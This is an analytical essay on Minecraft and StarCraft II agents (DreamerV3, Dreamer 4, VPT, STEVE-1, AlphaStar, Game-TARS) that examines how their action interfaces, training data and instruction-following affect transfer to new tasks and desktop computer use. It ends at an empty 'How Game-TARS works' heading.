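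Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". The networks did begin untrained and without data from human play, but the interface contains a lot of human knowledge about the task. Minecraft has more than 350 crafting recipes, and the action list includes only the seven needed to get a diamond, plus smelting iron. Each of those eight commands makes one of the rewarded items.

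### What DreamerV3 did not have to learn

A person crafts a tool in Minecraft by opening the inventory, dragging each item to the right slot with the pointer and taking the finished tool from another slot. DreamerV3 didn't have to do this, remember how the ingredients of a pickaxe fit into the crafting grid, load a furnace or read the number beside an item. It also didn't have to hold the mouse button down for three seconds to break a block.

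DreamerV3 still had to find trees and ore from a blurry image, climb over obstacles, turn to face the block it wanted to mine, survive, and learn to make sticks before a pickaxe. *Voyager*, a Minecraft agent based on a language model, skips several of these tasks by calling scripts that find and mine a named material.

The skills DreamerV3's interface left out are the ones relevant to desktop software. Minecraft's crafting screen and a file manager both involve moving a pointer, dragging objects and using menus, which DreamerV3 could not have learned through its interface, however long it trained. More than half of its commands (14 of 25) are specific to a particular Minecraft item or material.

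### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the next version of the algorithm, which plays Minecraft without these shortcuts. It uses mouse and keyboard actions, with 23 on-off outputs for the keyboard and a choice of 121 mouse movements. It crafts through the game's menus, and it receives a 640 by 360 image but no separate inventory list.

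Dreamer 4 avoids the exploration problem by learning from people. It trains on 2,541 hours of recorded play, including every key press and mouse movement, by contractors OpenAI paid for the VPT project. People hold the button down to break a block, so an agent that imitates them starts out doing the same. Dreamer 4 never interacts with the actual game during training.

Training has three stages. First, a large network learns to predict video of the game from past frames and actions. It then learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or opening a furnace. Finally, the agent practises those tasks inside its own world model using reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour. DeepMind used a similar penalty to keep AlphaStar close to human play.

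Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
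| The same without task prompts | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model already trained on images and text, gave the agent a useful start, but learning to predict Minecraft video gave it a better one. Practice in imagination then raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29% and produced the only diamonds, in about seven of the 1,000 episodes.

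During the test, the agents received instructions one at a time from a fixed list written by the researchers: collect ten logs, make 20 planks, make a crafting table and so on. The row without task prompts shows that the imitation agent almost never made an iron pickaxe without this list. DreamerV3 received no such instructions, although it was rewarded for reaching the same milestones.

Dreamer 4's 0.7% and DreamerV3's 0.4% are not a fair comparison of the two interfaces. Dreamer 4 had harder controls, but it also had human recordings, a written plan, twice as much time per episode and a network of two billion parameters instead of 200 million.

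The team also overstates the difference when it says Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. That figure is based on the 270,000 hours of web video that OpenAI gathered, but Baker and colleagues trained VPT on the roughly 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28.

### Do learned action effects hold elsewhere in Minecraft?

Most internet video has no record of what the player pressed, so Hafner and colleagues tested how many recorded actions the world model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only part of it, then measured how closely its predictions matched real footage. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, the model given 100 hours of actions scored 85% on PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, and 100% on SSIM, which compares their visual structure.

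A second experiment tested whether the model could apply what it had learned about actions in one part of Minecraft to other parts. Most of the game takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. Players can also reach the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has yellow ground and black towers. The researchers trained a model on video from all three but gave it actions only for the Overworld. To keep the Overworld footage separate from the rest, they left out long free-play recordings, in which players might have brought back Nether blocks.

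When the researchers then supplied actions in the Nether and the End, the model scored 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM. It had learned from the Overworld how turning or walking changes the picture, and it applied most of this to scenery it had seen only in video without key presses. It still needed that video. In an earlier trial, a model trained without any Nether video predicted the Nether poorly.

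The percentages measure 16-frame video predictions, which cover less than a second of play, and not how well an agent plays. Hafner and colleagues did not report testing Dreamer 4 on a task in the Nether. The controls were also the same in all three places, but a new game might have different ones.

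## What did VPT gain by using a keyboard and mouse?

Using a keyboard and mouse let VPT learn from far more human play than OpenAI could have paid people to record. The internet has a vast number of Minecraft videos, and people playing on a computer in those videos use the same controls as the agent. If OpenAI could work out which keys they had pressed, it could train the agent to press them too. The drawback is that these controls are almost impossible to learn by trial and error alone.

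VPT, short for Video PreTraining, refers to both the method and the agents it produced. Baker and colleagues also chose human controls for practical reasons. The people they hired could play the game normally, and nobody had to design a special interface for the agent.

### Working out what players pressed

AlphaStar could learn from recorded StarCraft games because the recordings include every command. A Minecraft video shows only the results of the player's actions, so OpenAI needed a way to infer the actions.

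OpenAI first hired players through the freelancing site Upwork, at $20 an hour. They used a version of Minecraft that saved their key presses and mouse movements along with the video. They mostly played survival mode, in which players start with nothing and have to gather or craft everything they need, but OpenAI also asked them to spend some time chopping trees. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that uses the video before and after each action to infer what the player did.

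The inverse dynamics model and the policy produce the same kind of output, but they see different parts of the video. For a clip of $T$ frames, the two networks estimate

$$p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t).$$

The policy has only the frames up to time $t$, because an agent playing the game can't see the future. The inverse dynamics model labels finished videos, so it can use the later frames as well.

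Suppose a player is standing between a tree and a cave. To predict the next action, the policy has to estimate what the player wants, which varies between players, so it takes a lot of video to learn how often people choose the tree. The inverse dynamics model also uses the next few frames. If they show the view swinging left, the player must have moved the mouse left, and the size of the swing shows how far. The model only has to learn how Minecraft responds to its controls, which is the same for every player.

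Baker and colleagues tested this by training both kinds of network on the same recordings. The inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient. On recordings it had not trained on, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It processes 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play, but the team kept only its labels for the middle 64. Nearly every label therefore draws on at least 1.6 seconds of video both before and after its frame.

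A recording error can blur the difference between the two networks. *Game-TARS* describes how small delays in recording software can pair a key press with a frame that already shows its effect. A policy trained on such data learns to infer actions from their results instead of deciding what to do, which doesn't help it play.

OpenAI needed much less labelled data than it used. The team trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of it, used each model to label the same set of videos, and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies crafted items only when the inverse dynamics model had been trained on at least 10 hours of recordings, and made crafting tables only when it had been trained on at least 50. Recording 100 hours would have cost about $2,000, and using more than that brought little or no improvement.

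### Imitating 70,000 hours of video

The team found its 270,000 hours of web video with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners". It rejected videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned terms such as PlayStation or multiplayer. It also paid workers to sort 8,800 video frames, then used those frames to train a classifier that removed footage of other game modes and footage with logos or a webcam picture on top. About 70,000 hours remained.

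The inverse dynamics model labelled all of this video, and the team trained a policy on it by behavioural cloning:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_T).$$

This is ordinary behavioural cloning, except that each $a_t$ is predicted by the inverse dynamics model rather than recorded from the player. The policy doesn't play the game at this stage, so it doesn't have to discover anything by exploring. Training a network of half a billion parameters took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

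People press no key and leave the mouse still on 35% of time steps, but early versions of the policy did nothing far more often, sometimes on more than 95%. Baker and colleagues fixed this by deleting the idle frames from the training data. They later found that deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better, but by then they had already trained their largest models. *Game-TARS* criticises the deletion of idle frames because waiting is sometimes the right thing to do.

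The resulting "foundation model" could chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and make a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals and climbed by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. But it rarely did the harder things, averaging 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play compared with the contractors' 5.44. Baker and colleagues call this zero-shot performance, although the model had trained on video of people doing the same things in the same game.

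The amount of video made a large difference. The team trained policies on different amounts, and only those with more than 5,000 hours made any crafting tables, so the contractors' recordings alone would not have been enough. The team then trained each policy further on about 420 hours of contractors building simple houses, after which only the policy that had started with the full 70,000 hours made stone tools.

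With a keyboard and mouse, an agent can attempt almost anything a human player did. Agents could also learn from video if researchers trained a model to label it with simplified commands, and MineRL's organisers had already converted human play into such commands. But somebody has to write the conversion, and any behaviour that the commands don't cover is lost.

### Practising for a diamond pickaxe

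Imitation alone did not get the agent very far into the game, so OpenAI continued with reinforcement learning. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. This is one step beyond finding diamonds, and proficient players usually need over 20 minutes. The agent earned rewards for the items needed along the way, from an eighth of a point for each of its first eight logs to 8 points for a diamond pickaxe.

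The outcome depended on what the network had learned beforehand. The "early-game model" in the table is the foundation model trained further to imitate about 3,000 hours of video from the start of the game.

| Starting point | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Occasional sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Foundation model | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
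| Early-game model, free to change | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Early-game model, held close to its earlier behaviour | Everything up to a diamond pickaxe |

The failure in the first row is unsurprising, given the 60 consecutive attack actions needed for a single log.

The last two rows differ because reinforcement learning can erase skills before they become useful. The early-game model had learned something about furnaces from video, but smelting earns nothing until the agent has gathered stone and iron ore. While it practises chopping trees, training can overwrite what it knows about smelting. The team therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_{\text{pt}}$:

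$$L = \rho \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The weight $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank after every round of training, so the agent gradually became freer to depart from human habits.

The best agent compares with people as follows.

| Item | VPT, share of ten-minute episodes | Contractors, share of episodes |
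|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the agent is at human level for iron pickaxes and diamonds, though clearly not for diamond pickaxes. They were the first to report an agent that made a diamond pickaxe. The comparison with people is loose, however. According to the instructions published with the code, contractors had 20 minutes, excluding time in menus, and OpenAI asked them not to look for villages, where chests can contain rare items. The human percentages appear to count only items obtained in the first ten minutes, and people who had 20 minutes may not have hurried. The agent had also practised this one task for about 1.4 million episodes, or more than 230,000 hours of play.

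VPT found diamonds much more often than DreamerV3, which found them in 0.4% of episodes despite having far easier controls. But VPT also had 70,000 hours of human video and about 170 times as much practice in the game. The comparison therefore shows that enough data can make up for a difficult interface, but it doesn't show that the keyboard and mouse helped VPT play.

### How VPT's controls work

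Twenty times a second, VPT receives an image of the game and outputs a combination of buttons and a mouse movement. It can use 18 keys and two mouse buttons, which would give more than a million combinations even without the mouse movement. Many of these are pointless, since pressing forward and back together leaves the player standing still. The team removed the redundant ones, which left

$$3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 2 + 1 = 8{,}641$$

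options. (The paper prints the total as 8,461, apparently by swapping two digits.) There are three pairs of opposed keys, such as forward and back, and the agent can press either key in a pair or neither. It can select one of nine item slots or none, and it can use or not use each of four other buttons: jump, attack, use and drop. The last factor of 2 is the choice of whether to move the mouse, and the extra 1 is the key that opens the inventory, which the agent always presses on its own.

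If the agent's first output includes moving the mouse, a second output selects one of 121 movements. VPT divides horizontal and vertical movement into 11 bins each, which are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. This lets the agent turn round quickly and also place an item in a small slot.

The team had first tried a simpler design, in which the network decided on each key separately. Such a network can't represent some human habits. Suppose that in the same situation, half of players walk forward and attack, while the other half step left and drop what they are holding. This network can only give each of the four keys a separate 50% chance, so it will often mix the two plans and do something that no player would. Choosing a whole combination of keys at once avoids this.

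The agent crafts items the way a person does. To make a crafting table, it presses E to open its inventory, after which moving the mouse moves a pointer instead of turning the camera. It can left-click to pick up a stack of planks, then right-click each of the four squares in the crafting grid to place one plank there. It then takes the finished table from another slot. The agent can also use the pointer to browse the game's recipe book.

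### General devices with Minecraft settings

Some parts of this design would suit almost any program, while others suit only Minecraft.

| Part | What is general | What is fitted to Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Key presses, alone or together | Only 18 keys, chosen for their use in the game |
| Mouse | Relative movement and two buttons | Eleven bins per direction, and no scrolling |
| Screen | Pixels, with no hidden game data | Images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels |
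| Inverse dynamics model | The method of inferring actions | Training on Minecraft recordings only |
| Training video | Any footage of people using the controls | Clips of survival mode without overlays |

The keyboard is the most obvious obstacle to using VPT outside Minecraft. OpenAI deliberately left out ordinary typing, which in Minecraft is useful only for searching the recipe book. The only letters the agent can press are W, A, S, D, E and Q, so it could not type most file names. The image size is another obstacle. The team chose 128 by 128 pixels because it was the smallest size at which Minecraft's menus were still readable, and most text on a desktop would be illegible at that size.

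VPT plays through MineRL, where the actions have names from the game, such as `attack`, `inventory` and `hotbar.1`, and the `camera` action takes an angle in degrees. Each action stands for a single button or a mouse movement, unlike DreamerV3's crafting commands, which are macros. An engineer could connect VPT's actions to a real keyboard and mouse fairly easily. Adding the missing keys would be harder, because the network would need new outputs and would have to learn when to use them.

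The trained network also depends on Minecraft in less visible ways. Before any fine-tuning, the smallest of three foundation models was the best at crafting, although the larger ones were better at predicting the actions in web videos. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger models had fit too closely to the look of web video, which may differ slightly from the version of the game used for testing. After a little training on recordings from that version, the largest model was the best. If this explanation is right, even a small change in the picture affected performance, and a spreadsheet differs from Minecraft far more than a compressed video of the game does.

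In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the version of VPT trained to make diamond pickaxes. They placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and used invisible barriers to keep it still. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. The scene was contrived, but the result suggests that the agent recognises trees partly from cues that work only in familiar settings.

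The VPT paper also points out that the agent can look back only 6.4 seconds, although making a diamond pickaxe takes it at least three minutes. The agent seems to track its progress using recent frames and a few informative earlier ones, such as the moment a block breaks. This works in Minecraft, where the next step is often clear from what the player is carrying, but it would work less well in an office task that depends on something the user read ten minutes earlier.

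VPT also had no reliable way to take instructions. In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a version on about 17,000 hours of captioned video, then gave it sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds". It collected more seeds, and it travelled further when the sentence was about exploring. But requests to craft a particular item had no effect, and the team could not get it to hunt or gather flowers. They judged its response to instructions too weak to be useful.

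### OpenAI's claim about computer use

In its announcement of VPT, OpenAI said that the keyboard and mouse made the model "quite general" and a step towards agents that can use computers. It wrote "we only experiment in Minecraft", but said it believed the results boded well for similar domains such as computer use. In the paper, Baker and colleagues also say that the method could be applied to any domain, but that their results come only from Minecraft.

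The claim about the method is more plausible than the claim about the model. Computer use also has plenty of video and few recorded actions, and the actions are often easy to infer. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* gives the example of a "K" appearing on the screen, which probably means the user pressed K. Copying is harder to detect because the screen may not change until the user pastes, but an inverse dynamics model can infer the copy from later frames that show the paste.

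Later researchers have tried the method on desktop software, with some success. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, trained an inverse dynamics model on more than 600,000 actions that a program had taken on web pages. In a test, the model identified 91.7% of actions correctly, including details such as where the user clicked. The researchers used it to label 53,125 tutorial videos from YouTube, then trained Qwen 2.5-VL, a small vision-language model, on the labelled videos. Qwen's success rate on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop, rose from 1.9% to 13.0%.

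Label quality mattered a great deal. UI-TARS-1.5, a model already trained for computer use, improved from 27.3% to 31.1% with the new labels. When Song and colleagues gave it the same videos with labels from a less accurate system, its score fell to 23.8%.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to extract 1.52 million actions from 39,000 videos. Its agent completed 15.8% of tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, compared with 9.3% for an agent trained only on human-annotated examples, though part of the gain appears to come from extra computation during the test. Both projects started with models already trained on a lot of text and images, so the videos were only one source of the agents' abilities.

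The company Standard Intelligence stayed closer to VPT by training its model, FDM-1, without starting from a language model. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, then used that model to label 11 million hours of screen video. Training on the labelled video gave better results on tests of mouse control than training on the contractors' recordings, but slower progress on typing, which the company blames on labelling errors. FDM-1 needed some different settings from VPT's. It has outputs for general typing and scrolling, sorts mouse movement into 49 bins per direction instead of 11, and can take in well over an hour of video.

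All three projects trained new inverse dynamics models and new agents, without reusing VPT's weights. They are evidence that the method can be reused, but they do not show whether skills learned in Minecraft help on a desktop. The same is true of later work on games. In *D2E*, for example, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe VPT's labelling as limited to Minecraft and train a new labeller on many games.

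### VPT as a test of the interface argument

*Game-TARS* criticises task-specific interfaces such as the Minecraft Protocol, the set of messages that the game exchanges with a server. A program that sends these messages directly would need entirely different ones for another game. VPT uses a keyboard and mouse instead, so it is a poor example of this problem.

VPT is a more useful test than AlphaStar of whether a keyboard and mouse are enough for transfer. AlphaStar had both a StarCraft-only interface and StarCraft-only training, so their effects are hard to separate. VPT had device-level actions, but all its gameplay data came from Minecraft. If it failed in another first-person game that used the same 18 keys, that would be evidence against the idea that a keyboard and mouse are enough. Baker and colleagues did not run that experiment. A desktop test would be less informative, since VPT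 might fail there because it couldn't type.

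## How well do these agents handle new tasks in their own game?

Unfamiliar controls can't explain an agent's failure at a new task in its own game, but its interface may still lack a command that the task requires. VPT learned new Minecraft tasks after further training, though most were short. There is much less evidence on AlphaStar and DreamerV3.

### Races, maps and versions of StarCraft II

StarCraft II's three races share one command interface but have different units and play very differently, so an AlphaStar agent that has played only as Protoss has not practiced commanding Terran units. Training a separate agent for each race was a sensible way to get strong play, but it doesn't show how much a Protoss agent's skill would have helped it learn Terran.

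In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu and colleagues instead trained each agent to play all three races on ten maps. They consider this harder because agents typically play better when trained on a single race. Their agents still won 90% of games against the original AlphaStar's imitation-only agent. One network can evidently play all three races well, although the team had also improved the architecture and training.

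The recorded games in the benchmark span two balance patches, updates in which Blizzard adjusts the rules. Mathieu and colleagues judged the differences small enough to ignore, so coping with both patches is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a major change. The agents also played their evaluation games on the same ten maps they had trained on, so those games do little to test how they handle new maps.

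Those results don't measure how an agent would play on an eleventh map. All of AlphaStar's commands would still work there, since a marine takes the same orders on every map. But the agent would have to work out from the terrain grids where to build and where an attack is likely to come from, and it might have learned those things separately for each training map.

### Reshaped controls in a small scenario

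Researchers also build small StarCraft II scenarios, and they often redesign the controls to suit them. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a map divided by a cliff, with two bridges across it. The agent commands five marines and can win by killing three, five or eight enemy marines, or by reaching a beacon. The scenario has no economy or fog of war, and the starting positions change in every episode.

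The recommended interface is far smaller than AlphaStar's. The agent sees a 32 by 32 piece of the minimap and a short list showing which units are alive and how healthy they are. With $E$ enemies on the map, each marine has

$$1 + 8 + E$$

possible commands: do nothing, step in one of eight directions, or attack a particular enemy. Against five enemies that makes 14 commands per marine, or about 540,000 combinations for the group.

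The team arrived at this design after several pilots. In one, the agent saw the game screen, and the researchers locked the camera to its marines so that it wouldn't have to learn where to look. The agent then tended to ignore enemies outside the picture. Once it had killed the ones it could see, it often stood idle until time ran out. Panda and colleagues later judged the results of this pilot unreliable because the list of available attack commands revealed where the enemies were. The final interface has no screen image, so the agent has no camera to control.

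The formula makes transfer difficult even within this one small map. An agent trained against three enemies has 12 outputs per marine, but the version with eight enemies needs 17. The unit list it receives also changes size. An engineer would have to alter the network before the agent could attempt the harder version. AlphaStar's pointer network avoids this problem.

A small action set does not guarantee success in a new scenario. Panda and colleagues trained new agents with these simple controls from scratch, using three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, for 10 million steps on each version of the map. When the beacon and the enemies were about equally far away, win rates generally stayed below 60%, and most failures were timeouts. The agents did better when the beacon was close, but they rarely won by fighting, even when they outnumbered the enemy. The study did not run AlphaStar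 on the map, so these results don't show how it would perform there.

### Adding text instructions to VPT

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) made VPT much better at following written instructions with only $60 of additional computing. Their agent, STEVE-1, is a version of VPT with the same keyboard and mouse outputs and an extra input for a goal.

The method relies on MineCLIP, an existing model trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP turns a 16-frame clip or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Clips and texts that match get similar embeddings.

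Lifshitz and colleagues first taught VPT to pursue goals given as video. They took recorded play, picked later moments at random and treated what was happening at each one as the goal of the actions before it. If a player was digging up dirt ten seconds into a recording, for example, the preceding ten seconds became a demonstration of how to reach that result. Nobody had to label the recordings by hand. During training, the network adds the goal's embedding $z$ to its own encoding $x_t$ of each frame,

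$$x_t \rightarrow x_t + Wz + b,$$

and learns to predict the player's next action by behavioural cloning. $W$ and $b$ are learned too.

A second, much smaller network converts text into the embedding of a matching video. The team trained it on 2,000 clips they labelled by hand, plus more text-video pairs they found using MineCLIP. When a user types "get dirt", the policy receives roughly the same goal as it would from a clip of someone digging.

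The agent still tended to ignore its goal and do what VPT usually does. To counter this, Lifshitz and colleagues ran the policy both with and without the goal at every step, then exaggerated the difference between the two sets of action scores:

$$\text{scores} = (1+\lambda)\, f(o, z) - \lambda\, f(o).$$

With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the agent collected 15 times as much wood as it did with $\lambda = 0$.

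When given the relevant instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as plain VPT. It also collected 3.3 to 8.1 times as much of each as OpenAI's own text-following version of VPT, which had twice as much time. Lifshitz and colleagues judged that STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of their 13 early-game tasks.

VPT's earlier training was essential for some of these tasks. A network that started from random weights and received the same goal training could collect dirt fairly well, but it couldn't find and chop down trees. This is good evidence that VPT's trained weights, and not just its method, can be reused for new Minecraft tasks.

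The new tasks were mostly short, however. When the researchers asked STEVE-1 directly for wooden planks or a tower, it almost never succeeded. It did better when they supplied the plan, making planks 70% of the time if they first told it to gather logs and building a tower 50% of the time if they first told it to gather dirt. Wording also mattered. STEVE-1 collected about 9 blocks of dirt on average when told to "get dirt", and about 27 when given a longer prompt that repeated the request in several ways.

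### The BASALT competitions

The MineRL BASALT competitions tested agents on four Minecraft tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score automatically. Agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build a pen containing two animals of the same kind, and build a house that matched the surrounding village. The tasks had no reward signal, so entrants used human demonstrations and feedback. Human judges chose the better performance from pairs of videos.

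The first BASALT competition was held in 2021, before OpenAI released VPT. The *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different approaches and performed similarly. For the 2022 competition, the organisers gave entrants VPT and a baseline that fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports the judges' ratings on a scale where 0 is the average for all the players they compared.

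| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| Second human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| GoUp, first place | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam, second place | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned VPT baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

Fine-tuned VPT did much better than random actions and far worse than people. Its clearest contribution was movement. All the 2022 agents could get around the world, which had not been true the year before, and the judges mainly distinguished them by how well they placed blocks and how coherently they behaved.

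The winning team, GoUp, used a fine-tuned VPT to walk around, separate image-recognition networks to spot things such as animals and flat ground, and scripts for much of the rest. To build a house, its agent ran hard-coded sequences for the pillars, walls and doors, which were macro actions written on top of VPT's general-purpose controls. GoUp's biggest lead over the other entrants was on the house-building task. UniTeam used VPT only to find the moment in the human demonstrations that most resembled the current situation, and its agent then copied what the person had done next.

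The competition probably understates what VPT could have learned, because the teams were small and training was limited. The organisers retrained each finalist's agent for at most four days on a single, already old graphics card, with no more than ten hours of human feedback. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the competition's data, describes VPT as difficult to fine-tune on new tasks because of its size.

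### The 800-task comparison

*Game-TARS* contains the broadest comparison of these agents in Minecraft, with more than 800 tasks. The ByteDance team divided the tasks into "embodied" tasks (exploring and handling objects in the 3D world), menu tasks such as crafting, and combat. Each task came with a written instruction and started in a world the agents had not seen. The table gives average success rates in percent.

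| Agent | Embodied | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 3.0 | – | 3.1 |
| OmniJARVIS | 24.4 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| OpenHA | 30.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| Game-TARS, trained further on games only | 50.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
| Game-TARS, with other data as well | 72.0 | 55.4 | 66.1 |

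The agents below DreamerV3 are all built on vision-language models. The first three rows measure different things, and none measures only how well the agent transfers, so they don't show that the older agents transfer much worse, even though they seem much weaker.

VPT has no working input for instructions, so its score measures how often its usual behaviour happens to complete the task. It may well pass a task like chopping down a tree, which it does anyway, but it can't be told to catch a fish. The 6.0% score is therefore weak evidence of whether VPT could learn the other tasks, and STEVE-1 is evidence that it could learn at least some of them.

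STEVE-1 does take instructions, so its 8.0% is more informative. It is also more surprising, given its 12 out of 13. Wang and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on a similar set of tasks for *OpenHA*, and it had near-zero success at many of the less familiar ones, such as fishing or defeating creepers (monsters that explode). They blame the narrow range of tasks used to develop earlier agents. Time may also have mattered. Lifshitz and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could finish in two and a half minutes, or 3,000 steps, while the *Game-TARS* team designed its tasks to take no more than 600 steps. STEVE-1 is also sensitive to wording, so instructions written for a different kind of model may not have suited it.

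DreamerV3's row is the hardest to interpret, because the agent learned only to work towards a diamond and has no input for any other goal. With its published action list, it also couldn't have attempted many of the tasks, because it has no command for equipping a sword, using a fishing rod or opening a menu. The lack of a menu command would explain the missing score. In this case, a task-specific interface prevents transfer even within the game it was made for. But *Game-TARS* doesn't describe in its main text how the team ran DreamerV3, including whether they kept that action list or retrained the agent, so the scores of 3.0% and 3.1% are best left out of any argument about what DreamerV3 can learn.

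### Where the baseline scores came from

The *Game-TARS* team had an interest in the outcome, and it seems to have reused some of the scores. The figures for VPT, STEVE-1 and JARVIS-VLA match, to the decimal, those in *OpenHA*, which was published a month earlier and shares a lead author, Zihao Wang. *OpenHA* has no result for DreamerV3, so the DreamerV3 figures must have come from elsewhere.

The numbers in the OmniJARVIS row also appear in *OpenHA*, but there they are the results for LatentHA, an agent that Wang and colleagues trained using OmniJARVIS's way of encoding actions. The score may therefore describe a reconstruction of OmniJARVIS rather than the original agent.

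The agents may also have had different time limits. VPT averaged 377 steps on embodied tasks, 396 in combat and 398 on menu tasks, where it almost always failed. This rise towards 400 as success nears zero suggests that the researchers stopped the older agents after 400 steps and counted each failure as 400. However, one version of Game-TARS averaged 406 steps on menu tasks, which would be impossible under that limit. If the older agents had only 400 steps and Game-TARS had 600, the comparison favoured Game-TARS, though extra time would hardly have closed a gap of 66 percentage points.

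The large gap between VPT and the vision-language agents is therefore probably real, but the agents' controls don't explain it. The most useful comparison is with TextVLA, a simpler agent that Wang and colleagues trained for *OpenHA*. It learned from recordings made for the VPT project and writes out key presses and mouse movements as text. It succeeded at 27.0% of embodied tasks, 25.8% of menu tasks and 10.0% of combat tasks, while VPT succeeded at 6.0%, 0.8% and 3.6%. Both agents used a keyboard and mouse, but TextVLA could read the instructions and started from a much larger model already trained on text, images and questions about Minecraft.

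## Is the interface the cause of poor transfer?

An interface can make transfer impossible, but there is little evidence that it is the main reason game agents transfer poorly. AlphaStar and DreamerV3 had specialised interfaces, but each also trained in a single game and couldn't follow instructions. *Game-TARS* changed all three at once, and its agent did well in several unfamiliar games. When researchers change only the interface, the effect ranges from almost nothing to very large, depending on the task and on what the agent can see.

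### How an interface could limit transfer

The simplest problem is that an agent's commands, or inputs such as AlphaStar's list of units, may not exist in the next program. Macro actions cause a less visible problem, because the agent doesn't learn the steps they replace. For example, DreamerV3 crafts with single commands, so it has no pointer skills to transfer.

The interface also affects whether researchers can combine recordings from different games. StarCraft recordings labelled with unit orders can't directly train a Minecraft network whose outputs include `craft_planks`. Key presses and mouse movements have the same form in every PC game, so Choi and colleagues could train one inverse dynamics model on several games. They then tested it on two games that were not in its training data. In the shooter Battlefield 6, it identified 63% of key presses correctly, which matched or slightly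 beat a single-game model. In the 2D game Ogu and the Secret Forest, it scored nearly 28%, compared with about 12% for the single-game model.

A team that has to build a new interface for every game will probably train on fewer games, because each interface takes work. The interface and narrow training are therefore not entirely separate explanations for poor transfer. But a general interface doesn't guarantee broad training. OpenAI trained VPT only on Minecraft, even though its controls would suit many PC games.

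### Other explanations

The three agents differ in their interfaces but share other limitations.

| Limitation | AlphaStar | DreamerV3 | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that work in only one game | Yes | More than half | No |
| Inputs that exist in only one game | Yes | Some | No |
| Macro actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training in only one game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Little or no ability to follow written instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

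Training in only one game could explain poor transfer even if the interface had no effect. An agent that has seen only Minecraft trees can do well in training without learning what trees look like in general.

Language matters because a new game usually comes with instructions. A model that can read "use the arrow keys to steer" starts with some idea of what to do, while VPT would have to learn the controls by pressing keys. It would also need to remember what each key did, but it can look back only 6.4 seconds.

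The older agents are also small. VPT has half a billion parameters and DreamerV3 has 200 million, so they have less capacity to learn varied skills than today's vision-language models. Those models also start with a lot of knowledge about images and text.

### How Game-TARS works

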